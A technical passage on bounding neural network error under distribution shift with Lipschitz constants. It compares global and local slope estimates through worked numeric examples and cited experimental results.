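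Suppose the loss is at most 1, and 20% of the test inputs move a distance of 1 into a part of the input space that had no training data, while the rest keep their old distribution. Treating the moved inputs separately adds at most 0.2 to the bound, whereas using a global Lipschitz constant of 100 adds 100 × 0.2 × 1 = 20. But if every input moves by 0.01 and crosses into a new part, treating them separately adds 1, while a global constant of 2 adds only 0.02.

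A local constant measured only near the training data can be misleading. For the steep function, suppose all the training inputs lie between 0 and 0.9 and have label 0. The network fits them perfectly, and its slope there is zero. If the test inputs lie between 1.1 and 2 and also have label 0, every prediction is wrong by 1, but multiplying the distance by the local slope gives a predicted change of zero. The global constant gives a valid limit of about 110, which is too loose to be useful.

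The shift term depends on the steepest slope along the lines that connect old inputs to their new partners. A developer with unlabelled test inputs can estimate this slope by sampling points on those lines and measuring the gradient. Khromov and Singh's results suggest that this estimate will often be close to the one from the training data. Mixing training and test examples or adding random noise to the inputs raised their estimate only slightly. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, adversarial changes to the images altered it by about 6% at most. But all these changes were fairly small or stayed between familiar examples. Sampling can also miss a narrow region where the slope is steep.

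Local estimates are better for judging a known shift, provided the developer treats the result as an estimate. A guarantee against unforeseen shifts requires a constant that holds for every input that could occur. Small networks can have useful constants of this kind, and so can the final softmax layer of a large network, where Chen and Xia's formula is exact. In Newhouse and colleagues' internet-text experiments, the only small constant enforced on a whole transformer reduced its accuracy by nearly half.
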